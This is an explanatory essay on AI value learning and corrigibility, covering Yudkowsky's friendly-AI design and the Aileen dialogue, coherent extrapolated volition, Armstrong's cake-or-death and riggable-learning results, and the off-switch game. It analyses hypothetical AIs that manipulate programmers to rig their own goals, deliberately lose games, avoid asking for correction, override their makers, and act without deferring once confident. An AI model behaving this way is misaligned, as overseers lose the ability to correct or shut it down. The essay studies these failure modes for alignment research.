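An AI that asks its programmers what friendliness is must already believe that they know. In Yudkowsky's 2001 design, this belief also comes from the programmers. They type that their statements are reliable, and the AI believes this because it treats their statements as reliable.

Most people would reject such an argument as an attempt to manipulate them. Yudkowsky thinks the argument's circularity is harmless as long as the claim is true. If the programmers say that each of 100 statements has a 95% chance of being true, and 95 turn out to be true, the AI was right to believe the programmers. But the circularity limits how far the AI can trust them.

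### Why assurances don't add up

Suppose a more mature AI reads about human nature on the internet and decides there is at least a 0.2% chance that its programmers are so biased in their own favour that they have vastly overstated their confidence in everything they told it. It asks whether it can trust them, and they say yes. Sound and deluded programmers would both give that answer, so the AI has no reason to change its estimate, however often they repeat it.

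Yudkowsky concludes that the AI will never be more than 99.8% confident of something just because its programmers said it. The exact limit is slightly higher, because deluded programmers are sometimes right by luck. Writing the assurance into the source code doesn't raise the limit, because the AI will eventually realise that the programmers wrote the code too. Exaggerating doesn't help either. If the programmers claim 99% confidence in 100 statements and only 95 are true, the AI will probably treat "99%" as 95% from then on.

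Evidence that the programmers don't control can reduce the doubt. Suppose sound programmers always get a checkable claim right, while deluded ones get each claim right 80% of the time. If ten claims all turn out to be right, the doubt falls from 0.2% to about 0.02%. The AI can test claims about chemistry this way, but at first it has no independent way to test claims about friendliness.

An AI that has a 0.2% doubt about its programmers has no reason to rebel. It should think its own reasoning is more likely than that to have gone wrong, so it still benefits from letting them check it. Honest mistakes are also manageable, because they are mostly independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the programmers are mistaken about X, and a 5% chance that they are mistaken about the method they taught the AI for checking claims like X. The chance that they are wrong about both is only 0.25%, so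 the method is a useful check. But suppose the 5% is instead the chance that they are lying about X. Programmers who lie about X have probably corrupted the method too, so the chance that both are wrong is close to 5%.

If the AI catches its programmers lying about something basic to its goals, and then telling more lies to protect the first, it has reason to doubt nearly everything they gave it, including its source code. Its next step depends on whether it has learned anything about its purpose from an independent source. Yudkowsky suggests in a footnote that *Creating Friendly AI* itself could be that source, provided that the Singularity Institute had no part in the deception.

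Yudkowsky uses the term "philosophical crisis" for an agent's discovery of something that undermines most of what its makers told it about its purpose. The agent might discover, for example, a prejudice that the programmers don't know they have, or a morality that exists independently of people. In a true crisis the AI is right, and a clear-thinking person who checked its reasoning would find no errors, even though it would seem to the programmers to have gone badly wrong. Yudkowsky suggests rehearsing such crises with the AI by asking it what it would have done if it had still had an earlier, worse design when it met a particular problem.

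### Learning more than the programmers said

An AI can depend less on its programmers' statements if it understands why the programmers made them. The traffic-control AI that pursues "Travelness" shows how this might begin. Its programmers told it "40 miles per hour" for each of thousands of vehicles, but never mentioned vehicle 4,145.

The agent could look for the shortest description that fits all the statements so far, which would be a general rule about vehicles. It could predict what the programmers would say next, assuming that Travelness doesn't change when they speak. Or it could study the programmers, since a brain scan would show that they were applying one general rule each time.

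Even a weak expectation can affect what the AI does. Suppose it gives a 10% chance to Travelness being stable over time, and a 10% chance to the programmers' saying "40" for this vehicle. Together these give a 1% chance that vehicle 4,145 should go at 40. If nothing counts equally against this, the AI will send the vehicle off at 40, though with a hundredth of the usual priority. If a programmer then says with "a confidence of 0.001%" that the vehicle should go at 39, the AI will still consider 40 more likely. Yudkowsky calls this a "tiny, tiny amount of programmer independence", and adds that it still comes entirely from what the programmers said earlier.

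People's moral opinions also have causes that an AI could learn. Suppose someone proposes that a friendly AI should give half weight to the wishes of people whose surnames end in "p". Most listeners would reject the proposal because they see no reason for it. If the proposer says that these people give 90% of all mime performances, the listeners can dispute the figure or deny that it matters. Either way, they rely on something more general than an opinion about surnames. Yudkowsky calls such underlying causes "shapers".

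An AI that knew the shapers could correct its programmers by their own standards. If a programmer approves of an action because of a sound principle and a false belief, the AI can keep the principle, replace the belief with a true one, and work out what the programmer should have said.

In a June 2002 message, Yudkowsky described how the AI might go further. It would model a programmer's altruism as the product of a personal history and an emotion that nearly all people share, then work out what the programmer would say if that emotion were stronger. If the programmers recognised the result as better than their own philosophy, the AI could begin to treat altruism as the reason their statements are moral, rather than only as part of the explanation for those statements. Yudkowsky expected the programmers to come to trust the AI's moral judgement over their own in this way.

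### The rule that eliminates itself

An AI that examines what caused its programmers' statements has to decide which of those causes to respect. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that sets out to type "friendly" but finds a stray "q" after the first two letters. Unless it has a specific reason to think "frqendly" is better, it deletes the "q". A bug in the AI's own code is like the "q", because it came between what the programmers intended and what they built. The AI should therefore want to remove the bug, even if it is in the part that stores the AI's goal. Yudkowsky calls this reasoning "causal validity semantics". It relies on his rule of derivative validity: "Effects cannot have greater validity than their causes".

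The rule makes it harder for an AI to reason its way into a crisis about its values. Suppose it suspects that human values are so mistaken that it would do better to look for a purpose on its own. It got its standards from people, so if human values are worthless, the standards it would use in the search are worthless too. It would have to explain where else a purpose could come from. Yudkowsky grants that this argument doesn't prove an AI should have a human purpose. It only keeps the AI from dismissing its makers' values while trusting the values it got from them.

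However, nothing in the rule says to stop at the programmers:

1. A value can't be more valid than whatever caused it.
2. The AI got its values from its programmers, who got theirs from evolution and culture, and evolution began with chemicals that copied themselves.
3. Before those chemicals existed, there were no valid causes.
4. So no value is valid.
5. The AI applies the rule only because it values doing so, and by step 4 that value isn't valid either.

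One way out is to suppose that evolution happened to produce minds that match some timeless standard, but under the rule, the standard's validity then needs a source too. An objective morality would satisfy the rule if it could be proved to any mind, even one that starts with no values. Yudkowsky wrote that we want "a Meaning of Life that can be explained to a rock", but there may not be one. He had spent a year or two acting only on the possibility that there is, but by 2001 he considered it one possibility among several.

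If there isn't, the AI could accept that valid things originally came from invalid causes, or it could use the rule only to find definite errors, such as the stray "q". Either way, it would judge each part of its philosophy by the rest, which Yudkowsky calls renormalization. He admitted he was "still slightly shaky on this part".

The argument shows that the rule can't give an agent a reason to discard all its values, because by the last step the agent has no reason to do anything. But it doesn't show that any values are valid. Someone who thinks that nothing matters can accept all five steps and give up the rule along with everything else. The order in which an agent discards things could also matter. Eurisko's rule against machine-made rules did little damage because the program happened to delete it early, whereas an AI might discard a great deal before it discarded the rule of derivative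 validity. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI that lost all its values would shut down in an orderly way because its programmers had prepared for this.

Renormalization should work well against a single odd principle, such as the one about surnames, because so many other principles count against it. It works less well against a large, consistent set of bad values that support one another. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to distrust any claim that supports itself and could just as easily support its opposite, but a detailed and cruel philosophy might not be so easy to reverse.

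*Could Anything Be Right?* (2008) argues that someone who distrusts their moral intuitions because evolution produced them is relying on another intuition, that evolution is a poor source of morality. If they throw out everything evolution gave them, they also throw out their reason for doing so. One commenter recommended doubting a few things at a time, like a crew replacing rotten planks while the ship is at sea. Another objected that the starting point is still arbitrary, and that an intuition found in our DNA has no better claim to being right than a command to murder found on a tablet. Both may be right, since an agent has to start from the values it has, and those values may be bad.

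### The stone tablet

In *The Moral Void* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines that someone finds an objective morality written on a stone tablet in the fabric of the universe, and that it reads "Pain Is Good". By the rule of derivative validity, no source could be better, since the tablet's validity doesn't derive from anything else. Yudkowsky asks readers what they would have wished the tablet to say, and suggests, "Maybe you should just do that?"

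He worried that an appeal to a higher source can stop people from using their own judgement. In 1966 the psychologist Georges Tamarin told 1,066 Israeli schoolchildren the biblical story of Joshua, whose army killed everyone in Jericho. When he asked whether Joshua had acted rightly, 66% approved and 26% totally disapproved. He told 168 other children the same story with Joshua replaced by a "General Lin" in ancient China, and 7% approved while 75% totally disapproved.

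One commenter said they would obey the tablet. They had an intuition that pain is bad, but they would count it as one more of the many false intuitions people have had. They said they couldn't write a tablet of their own "because so could a psychopath".

The commenter is right that bad people can follow their own intuitions too, but obeying tablets doesn't avoid the problem, because readers still have to decide which tablets state what is right, using only their own minds. An AI is in a similar position with its programmers. If it does whatever they type, they can make it do anything, but if it overrules them whenever they contradict its present values, they can't correct those values.

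### What Aileen could not represent

Yudkowsky addressed this problem in an imaginary conversation between a programmer and an AI called Aileen, which he posted to the SL4 list in June 2002. They discuss his earlier stories about AIs that misunderstand the instruction to love their mommy and daddy. The programmer points out that the people in those stories are horrified by the AI they built, and tells Aileen to treat such horror as a sign that they made a mistake in building it.

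Selfish programmers might be horrified that their AI had grown more intelligent, become altruistic, and would no longer make them kings of the world, so programmers' horror isn't a certain sign that an AI has gone wrong. Aileen asks how she could tell the difference. The programmer answers that the selfish group would change their minds if they became more intelligent, while the people in the stories would not.

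Aileen then asks what to do if greater intelligence made every human selfish. The programmer tells her, tentatively, to value all six billion people equally, and future people as well, even if every enhanced human disagreed about the future ones. So he overrules even the test of what smarter people would think when he finds its answer terrible, and falls back on his own moral judgement, much as Yudkowsky later recommended for the stone tablet.

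The programmer wants Aileen to assume, while she is still less intelligent than people, that when her programmers are horrified, they are right and she is wrong, "even if it seems structurally impossible". He reasons that people can probably repair the damage later if she goes along with programmers who are wrong, but can't if she defies programmers who are right.

Suppose the first mistake causes a loss of 1 and the second a loss of 1,000. If Aileen is 95% sure that she is right, her expected loss is 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 if she agrees and 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 if she refuses, so she should agree. But the AIs in the stories had no doubt at all, because their mistakes followed from the foundations of their reasoning. An agent that is 100% sure it is right expects no loss from refusing.

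Aileen says that in such a situation her foundations would override the programmer's rule, and that she can't give the rule priority without distorting her basic rules of reasoning. The programmer suggests that she always allow for some chance that any statement is wrong, since the world might have begun five minutes ago, with false memories. Aileen replies that this helps only slightly, because general doubt doesn't favour the programmers' side of a dispute.

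He then points out that all her reasoning depends on her programmers' intentions. If they built her wrongly, the error could affect even the beliefs she is surest of, so she has a specific reason to doubt herself when they are horrified. If she has found a mistake of theirs, she will probably still be able to see it after cooperating with them for a while. She replies, "Okay, I can represent it now."

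Aileen also concludes that if the programmers try to make her agree by contradicting what they taught her about recognising mistakes, they are more likely to be wrong, and agreeing may be a mistake that nobody can repair. This is sensible because the argument for cooperating assumes that she will keep her ability to notice errors. But honest programmers who had taught her badly would also need to contradict their earlier lessons, so she would have to judge their motives using the lessons they were trying to replace.

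### Hibbard's critique and Yudkowsky's later verdict

In the same message, Yudkowsky wrote that the design seemed to him "structurally inescapable". He thought anything he could imagine going wrong would look wrong to the AI too, because the AI would see him as a fallible programmer. He had been tentatively ready to say so since 2000, and considered those two years "a fairly good track record on my personal timescale".

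The following May, in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) objected that the design never rigorously defined the words it depended on, such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", and that it defined friendliness in a way only a superintelligent AI could work out. Until then, the design left the AI's values to "programmers", who Hibbard argued would in practice work for corporations that wanted profits or governments that wanted power. He thought only a public movement and government regulation could make such organisations build AI for everyone's benefit. He also thought Bayesian reasoning alone was not enough to model intelligence.

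Yudkowsky replied the next day. He rejected the political argument because, he said, anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could also give it values that fairly represented humanity. People who fought over whose values it should have were "simply fighting over who gets to commit suicide", because they wouldn't understand the problem well enough to succeed. On the definitions, he called his theory "confessedly incomplete". A finished version would have to describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, information that reaches the AI's senses, and computations it knows how to perform. It would also have to specify how to teach the AI.

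The concession matters for Aileen. The programmer tells her that if she can "validly contradict" him, she should rely on still being able to see a mistake. Without a definition of "validly", she can't tell a real philosophical crisis from her own error.

Hibbard answered that any sufficiently intelligent mind would model the events that led to its creation and judge them. He regarded a failure to do so as a flaw in intelligence rather than safety, and argued that designers should make AI safe by choosing its initial values. He proposed starting with simple measures of human happiness, which would grow more complex as the AI learned, just like a baby's love of warmth and milk grows into love for its mother.

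Hibbard was right that an intelligent AI would know where it came from, but how it judged its origins would depend on its values. A paperclip maker that learned that its goal came from a typing error would consider the error fortunate. For an AI to see such an error as something to correct, its makers have to give it a value to that effect, and the rule of derivative validity is an attempt at one. In this respect, Yudkowsky's design is an example of Hibbard's claim that values can only come from values. Yudkowsky pointed out a problem with Hibbard's own proposal in his 2006 paper on global risk, where he asked what a superintelligence hard-wired to recognise human happiness would do with the galaxy. Hibbard (2006) complained that Yudkowsky had confused this proposal with a failed US Army experiment.

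By then Yudkowsky was asking people to redirect links from *Creating Friendly AI* to newer work. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he wrote that he had changed his mind in late 2002, only months after the Aileen dialogue, when he realised what the AI he had proposed in 1997 would really have done. He blamed himself for having made excuses for going ahead when he didn't yet know enough, and didn't single out the rule of derivative validity or any other part of the 2001 design. Even after he noticed the problem of friendly AI, he had not told himself to stop, because he didn't really believe a mistake could kill everyone. He decided he should have refused to go ahead until he knew it was safe.

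According to a later forum thread, *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, Yudkowsky insisted that the 2001 study was obsolete, though a few people at the institute thought it made important points that appeared nowhere else. One participant wrote that it had largely been replaced by coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's later proposal that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

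## Pursuing a value known only by description

When Yudkowsky moved on to coherent extrapolated volition, he kept the idea from his 2001 design that programmers describe a value they can't fully state and the AI works out the rest. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) illustrates this idea with a sealed envelope. Someone writes a set of values on a piece of paper, seals it in an envelope, and creates an agent with human-level intelligence whose final goal is to realise, as far as possible, the values described inside.

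The agent hasn't read the letter, but it can guess which value the letter describes. People are more likely to ask for less suffering, or for higher returns to shareholders, than for every lake to be covered with plastic bags. The agent will favour actions that serve the more likely values. It will also want to open the envelope early, because it can serve almost any value better once it knows what the value is.

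Bostrom expects the agent to be careful in the meantime. Turning the planet into computers could give it more computing power but would kill everyone, which would be an irreversible mistake if the letter turned out to be about human welfare. Suppose the conversion would gain 100 if the letter is about something else and lose 1,000 if it is about welfare. The agent will hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in eleven chance that the letter is about welfare. An agent that was nearly certain the letter asked for paperclips would therefore show little restraint.

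Bostrom goes on to discuss several difficulties that the story leaves out. The goal has to refer to the letter as it was at a particular time. Otherwise the agent could replace the letter with one that is easier to satisfy, such as a wish that every whole number have a larger one. But if the programmers define time by a clock, the agent may reset the clock. The agent might also understand perfectly what the writer meant and still pursue another reading of the words. The programmers would ideally install the goal early, when the agent is still too simple to represent human concepts. In practice there is no letter, so the agent would have to infer people's values from something like their brains.

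### Averaging over possible values

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gave the idea a mathematical form. As an alternative to agents trained by reward, he proposed "value learners", which maximise a utility function they don't know at first, provided that their designers tell them what counts as evidence about it. In Bostrom's version of the formula, the agent performs the act

y* = arg max_y Σ_w P(w | E, y) × [ Σ_U U(w) × P(V(U) | w) ]

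The symbols mean the following:

- *y* is an act that the agent could perform, and "arg max" picks out the act that makes the rest of the formula largest.
- *w* is a possible world, which includes everything that will happen in it.
- *E* is the agent's evidence so far, and P(w | E, y) is the probability of *w* given that evidence if the agent performs *y*.
- *U* is a candidate utility function, and U(w) is the number it gives to *w*.
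- V(U) is the statement that *U* is the right function, by a test that the designers supply. For the envelope, it means "the letter describes *U*". P(V(U) | w) is the probability of this statement if *w* is the actual world.

Suppose the letter asks either for as many wells as possible (U₁) or for as many schools as possible (U₂), and the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that it asks for wells. The agent can afford ten wells or eight schools. If it builds wells without reading the letter, there are two possible worlds, both with ten wells. In one the letter asks for wells, so only U₁ counts, and in the other it asks for schools, so only U₂ counts. Building wells is therefore worth

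0.7 × (10 × 1 + 0 × 0) + 0.3 × (10 × 0 + 0 × 1) = 7

Without reading the letter, building schools has an expected value of 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, and building wells has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7. If opening the envelope uses up a tenth of the budget, the agent can then build nine wells or the equivalent of 7.2 schools, whichever the letter asks for. This has an expected value of 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 7.2 = 8.46, so the agent pays to read the letter. The off-switch game, a later model of when a robot would let a person turn it off, similarly compares acting on a guess with finding out first.

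The sum assumes that a well under U₁ is worth as much as a school under U₂, and the agent can't check this by reading the letter. If U₂ gave each school a value of 3, eight schools would be worth 0.3 × 24 = 7.2, and an agent that couldn't open the envelope would build schools instead. The designers have to choose the scale and the set of functions the agent considers. If the right function isn't in the set, the agent won't arrive at it however much evidence it gets, and one reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 21* doubted that the designers could put together a set that included an adequate one.

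Bostrom calls the full calculation "wildly computationally intractable" and values the formula mainly because it isolates the hard part, defining V. Petersen (2016) remarks in *Superintelligence as superethical* that the formula pushes most of the problem back a step, and also asks whether an agent can learn a final goal at all.

### Descriptions that the agent can change

An obvious definition of V is that the right function is whatever the programmer wants. Yudkowsky, in *Morality as Fixed Computation* (2008), imagines an AI with the goal "Do what I want" and gives some utilities that it might assign:

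| | 20 of X exist | 30 of Y exist |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer weakly wants X | 20 | 0 |
| Programmer strongly wants Y | 0 | 60 |

The programmer starts out wanting X, which is hard to make. The AI can score 20 by making X, or 60 by changing the programmer to strongly want Y and then making Y. Y might be something stable and easy to make, such as iron atoms. The AI in the 2001 dialogues that offered to rewire its programmer's brain had found the same loophole.

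Yudkowsky argues that designers can't patch this. If the AI ignores how strongly the programmer wants things, it will still prefer a programmer who wants something it can supply with near certainty. If they forbid the AI to change the programmer, it can't talk to him, because conversation changes people. If they forbid particular methods, it has a reason to look for other methods.

The loophole closes if the description refers to what the programmer wants now, before the AI has done anything. Only the top row of the table then counts, and a programmer who has learned to love iron adds nothing to the AI's score. Yudkowsky compares the two descriptions to two calculators. When someone presses "2 + 3", one calculates 2 + 3. The other calculates what it will itself display, so anything it displays is correct. He thinks people ask moral questions in the first way, since we don't ask someone to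 make us want something easy to get. A commenter replied that people who study ascetic philosophies do ask for that. Another answered that those people are changing only their instrumental values.

A proposal by Paul Christiano, reported by Bostrom, fixes the description even more firmly. The designers obtain an exact mathematical specification of one human brain and of a virtual environment containing a computer with unlimited power. The right utility function is whatever that brain would output after working in that environment. This output is a mathematical fact, like the sum of 2 and 3, so the AI cannot change it, though it may find it very hard to calculate.

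A description fixed to what people want now also preserves their mistakes. If the programmer later changes his mind for good reasons, the AI will treat his new opinion only as evidence of what he used to want. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post imagined that someone had reprogrammed everyone to enjoy murder. An AI with a fixed description might try to undo this, whereas one that kept updating its description would help with the murders. But the same commenter asked whether a time traveller from 1800 should refuse to listen to modern arguments against slavery. The philosopher Toby Ord asked whether someone whose preferences change starts to mean something different by "should", or is wrong either before or after the change. A description that handles both the murders and the time traveller has to distinguish learning from tampering.

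### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a description of what an AI should pursue. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense, Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what he wants in this sense his "volition". The AI would act on the volition of humanity. It would start from people as they are and work out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together.

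The third condition covers the kind of person someone hopes to become, as well as the facts they lack. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. The AI predicts that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so it doesn't count killing Steve as part of Fred's volition.

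Bostrom mentions the option of having the AI start from the people alive when its makers create it. In that case, reprogramming those people later won't change the answer. The arguments against slavery still count, because they would persuade people who knew more.

Predictions like these may be unreliable, so Yudkowsky suggests three rough measures for judging them. "Spread" is how unpredictable a volition is, "muddle" is how far it contradicts itself, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now. All three should make the AI more reluctant to act, especially to bring something about rather than prevent it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves would greatly value cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying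 the cheesecakes that exist. If the extrapolation as a whole is too chaotic, the young AI should call a programmer or shut down. If the AI does find a clear answer, it may be to replace the extrapolation with something else entirely.

There may be no single answer. Bostrom compares this worry to mixing everybody's favourite dishes, which is unlikely to produce a good meal. He replies that the AI is supposed to act only where people's volitions agree, and people who may never agree on a menu can still agree that food shouldn't be poisonous. This limit makes the proposal safer but less useful, since it leaves the most disputed questions undecided. Bostrom adds that a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist could both accept the proposal, because each expects better-informed people to adopt his or her view. At least one of them is wrong, and might stop supporting the proposal after seeing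 the result.

Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, uses theorems from ethics to argue that any utility function for what is good for a population must violate some strong moral intuition. If so, idealised people who agreed on what is good would also have to agree on which intuition to give up.

The answer may also depend on how the AI carries out the extrapolation. Suppose a woman is torn between her duties to her family and to strangers. There is a persuasive book on each side, and whichever she reads first will make the other seem shallow, so what she would want after reading both depends on the order. Yudkowsky would count this as spread and have the AI leave the matter open. But the programmers must choose how to measure spread and whose volitions to include. Bostrom asks whether to include embryos, the dead, future people, animals and digital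 minds. The AI could later revise these choices by asking what people would want, but it would have to use the original choices to find out.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that different starting definitions may lead to different results, each best by its own standard. He is content with any result that is "a Nice Place to Live". But to know whether a result is one, he would need some standard other than the extrapolation, and the obvious candidate is his own present judgement.

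Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. This might prevent a catastrophe, but it could also prevent moral progress. He points out that even most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage if they had been shown America in 2000.

### Cake or death

Even a learner with a good description of its values may have reason to avoid learning what that description refers to. Armstrong's *Cake, or death!* (2012) describes an agent that thinks cake and death are equally likely to be what it should give people. It can produce one cake or three deaths, and each cake or death counts for 1 if it is the right thing to produce. The agent can also ask its programmer first, without penalty, and the answer will tell it which is right.

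A naive learner scores every outcome by its current 50% weights, even outcomes in which the programmer has already answered. The gardening robot likewise judged outcomes by the current strengths of its goals. The learner values one cake at 0.5 and three deaths at 1.5, so asking, which is equally likely to lead to either, is worth 1 on average. It doesn't ask, because causing three deaths straight away is worth 1.5.

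Dewey's formula avoids this mistake because P(V(U) | w) depends on what the programmer says in each world. One cake is worth 1 in the world where he says "cake", and three deaths are worth 3 in the world where he says "death". Asking now has an expected value of 2, so the agent asks. *Value learners and wireheading* describes a sandwich-delivery drone that must also judge its actions by the utility function it will have afterwards.

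The repaired agent can still go wrong if it predicts that the programmer will say "cake". Armstrong supposes that its weights change when it hears an answer, but not when it predicts one. Asking would then commit it to one cake, worth 1, while not asking would keep its weights at 50% and let it cause three deaths, worth 1.5.

| Agent | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1 | 1.5 |
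| Repaired, doesn't know the answer | 2 | 1.5 |
| Repaired, foresees "cake" | 1 | 1.5 |

Ordinary evidence is different, because someone who is certain that an accurate thermometer outside would read 30 degrees already knows that it is hot. Armstrong therefore requires that, for every act *a*, the probability the agent expects to give V(U) after *a* must equal the probability it gives V(U) now. The agent that foresees "cake" breaks this rule, because it knows that asking would raise its probability for cake from 50% to 100%. If it obeyed the rule, it would already be sure that cake was right and would value the three deaths at zero.

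A commenter suggested that the problem came from Armstrong's definition of a world. In his example, a world where nobody asks the programmer contains no answer. If each world also specified what the programmer *would* say if asked, an agent that foresaw the answer "cake" could infer which world it was in, and the problem would disappear.

An agent that breaks the rule can also choose whom to ask. In *Cake or death toy model for corrigibility*, it can ask any of 100 people called Harry, who would all say "cake", or one called Gertrude, who would say "death". With the figures above, asking Gertrude is worth 3, compared with 1 for asking a Harry. *Proper value learning through indifference* describes subtler methods that programmers might never notice, such as asking leading questions or choosing the order in which to process evidence.

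Armstrong's rule misses some cases. Suppose the agent doesn't know whether cake or death is harder to produce, and is about to overhear that the right task, whichever it is, is the hard one. Hearing this would leave its probabilities for cake and death at 50%, so the rule permits the update. But if the hard task will yield 1 and the easy one 3, the agent expects 1 if it listens and 2 if it avoids listening. *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death* extends the rule to combined statements such as "the right task is the hard one". If the agent knows that it would believe such a statement after listening, it must already believe it.

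### Learning that the agent cannot rig

Armstrong had looked for remedies that would make an agent indifferent to the direction of its own learning, as in Armstrong (2015), *Motivated Value Selection*. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, instead ask what kind of learning leaves nothing to steer. They use a reward function, *R*, which gives a number to each complete history of the agent's actions and observations. A learning process is a rule that gives the probability of each *R* after each history *h*. They define two properties:

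- A process is **unriggable** if the average reward function that the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever it does. Otherwise it is riggable.
- A process is **uninfluenceable** if the right reward function depends only on the environment, μ, which determines how the world responds to each thing the agent might do. In symbols, there are fixed probabilities P(R | μ) such that P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h).

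The equation means the agent can learn about its reward only by learning which environment it is in. Its history provides evidence about the correct reward but doesn't determine it. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

Their running example is a child who asks one parent which career to aim for and accepts the answer. The banker reward function gives 10 for being a banker, and the doctor reward function gives 1 for being a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because choosing a parent means choosing a career. If both parents will give the same answer but the child doesn't know which, the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent independently has an even chance of giving either answer, the process is unriggable, because the odds are the same whichever parent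 the child asks. But it is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent decides the career.

An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent will play at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins instead. White and black are still equally likely to be the side it wants to win, so the swap doesn't count as rigging. The agent will swap anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

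Riggable processes can also make an agent waste reward. If asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions, a child who knows what each parent will say still asks her, because becoming a banker then yields 10 − 1 = 9, more than the 1 from becoming a doctor. Yet asking the father and then choosing the same career would give a higher reward under both functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice, while every riggable process leads to it under some relabelling of the reward functions.

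Their solution can be explained with the envelope example. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't influence its goal. An agent told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write the letter itself. If the agent is instead told to maximise what the envelope *would have* contained in an hour if nobody had turned it on, it can still write a letter, but doing so gives it no information about what the envelope would have contained. Designers can apply the same idea to any learning process by defining the right reward as the one the agent would have learned by following some fixed policy, whatever it actually does.

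Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid where an agent could walk to either parent, to some money or to a stethoscope, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. The fixed policy for the "counterfactual" agent was to go and ask the mother, so her answer defined the right career. The ordinary agent gave each career a 50% probability until it heard an answer, then accepted the first one it heard.

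| Parents' answers | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" (known) | Visits the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" (known) | Asks nobody and takes the money: expects 4.9, really gets −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer: expects 5.2, really gets 2.45 | Asks the mother: 5.0 |

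In the second row, the ordinary agent avoids asking for the same reason as Armstrong's agent that foresees "cake". The counterfactual agent doesn't need to ask, because it already knows what the mother would have said.

The drawback is that people can't revise the process once it is running. Armstrong and colleagues write that a learning process that people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable. The designers must therefore decide a great deal in advance, including exactly what counts as a "parent" and as "asking". If they defined the right career by the mother's answer and later realised that they should have included the father's, the counterfactual agent would have no reason to accept the correction. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to change.

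Another drawback of the instruction about what the envelope would have contained is that people can't open the envelope to check the agent's guess. Once they turn the agent on, nobody will ever write the letter they would have written without it.

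## Whether uncertainty about value makes an agent accept correction

The agent with the sealed envelope pays to read the letter because knowing the letter's values helps it serve them better. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues argued that similar reasoning would lead a robot to leave its off switch alone, because it learns something about what its owner wants if she reaches for the switch. Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets its makers correct it or switch it off. If the argument works, an agent that is unsure what people value will be corrigible without a separate instruction to obey.

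### The off-switch game

A robot is considering some act, such as booking a hotel for its owner. The act is worth U to her, which may be positive or negative. She knows U, while the robot only has a probability for each value it might take. The robot wants whatever is best for her. It moves first, and can do one of three things:

- act at once, bypassing the switch, which is worth U;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
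- defer, which means proposing the act and waiting. The owner then lets the robot go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

A rational owner allows the act if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Deferring is therefore worth U if the act is good and 0 if it is bad. Acting at once does equally well with a good act but worse with a bad one. Shutting down does equally well with a bad act but worse with a good one. So deferring is never worse than either, and it is strictly better on average if the robot thinks the act might be good and might be bad. Its advantage over the next best option is

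Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

The first quantity is the expected gain the robot would give up by shutting down, and the second is the expected loss it would risk by acting.

Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 and shutting down is worth 0. Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the owner stops the act whenever it is bad.

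This works only because the owner's decision depends on U. If lightning disabled the robot half the time regardless of U, waiting would be worth −1, half of −2, and the robot would do better to shut itself down.

### When people make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car already knows what it should do and the toddler's decision would give it very little information.

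Suppose the owner decides wrongly with probability e, so that she sometimes stops a good act or allows a bad one. In the example above, deferring is then worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e. This is better than shutting down as long as she is wrong less than 43% of the time. But the robot becomes much less tolerant of mistakes as it grows surer that the act is good:

| Chance that the act is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Robot defers if e is below |
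|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14e | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01e | 0.2% |

If the robot is 99% sure and the owner errs 5% of the time, it acts without asking. Even if it heard her object, it would calculate an 84% chance that she was mistaken. A completely certain robot would not defer to anyone who ever made mistakes.

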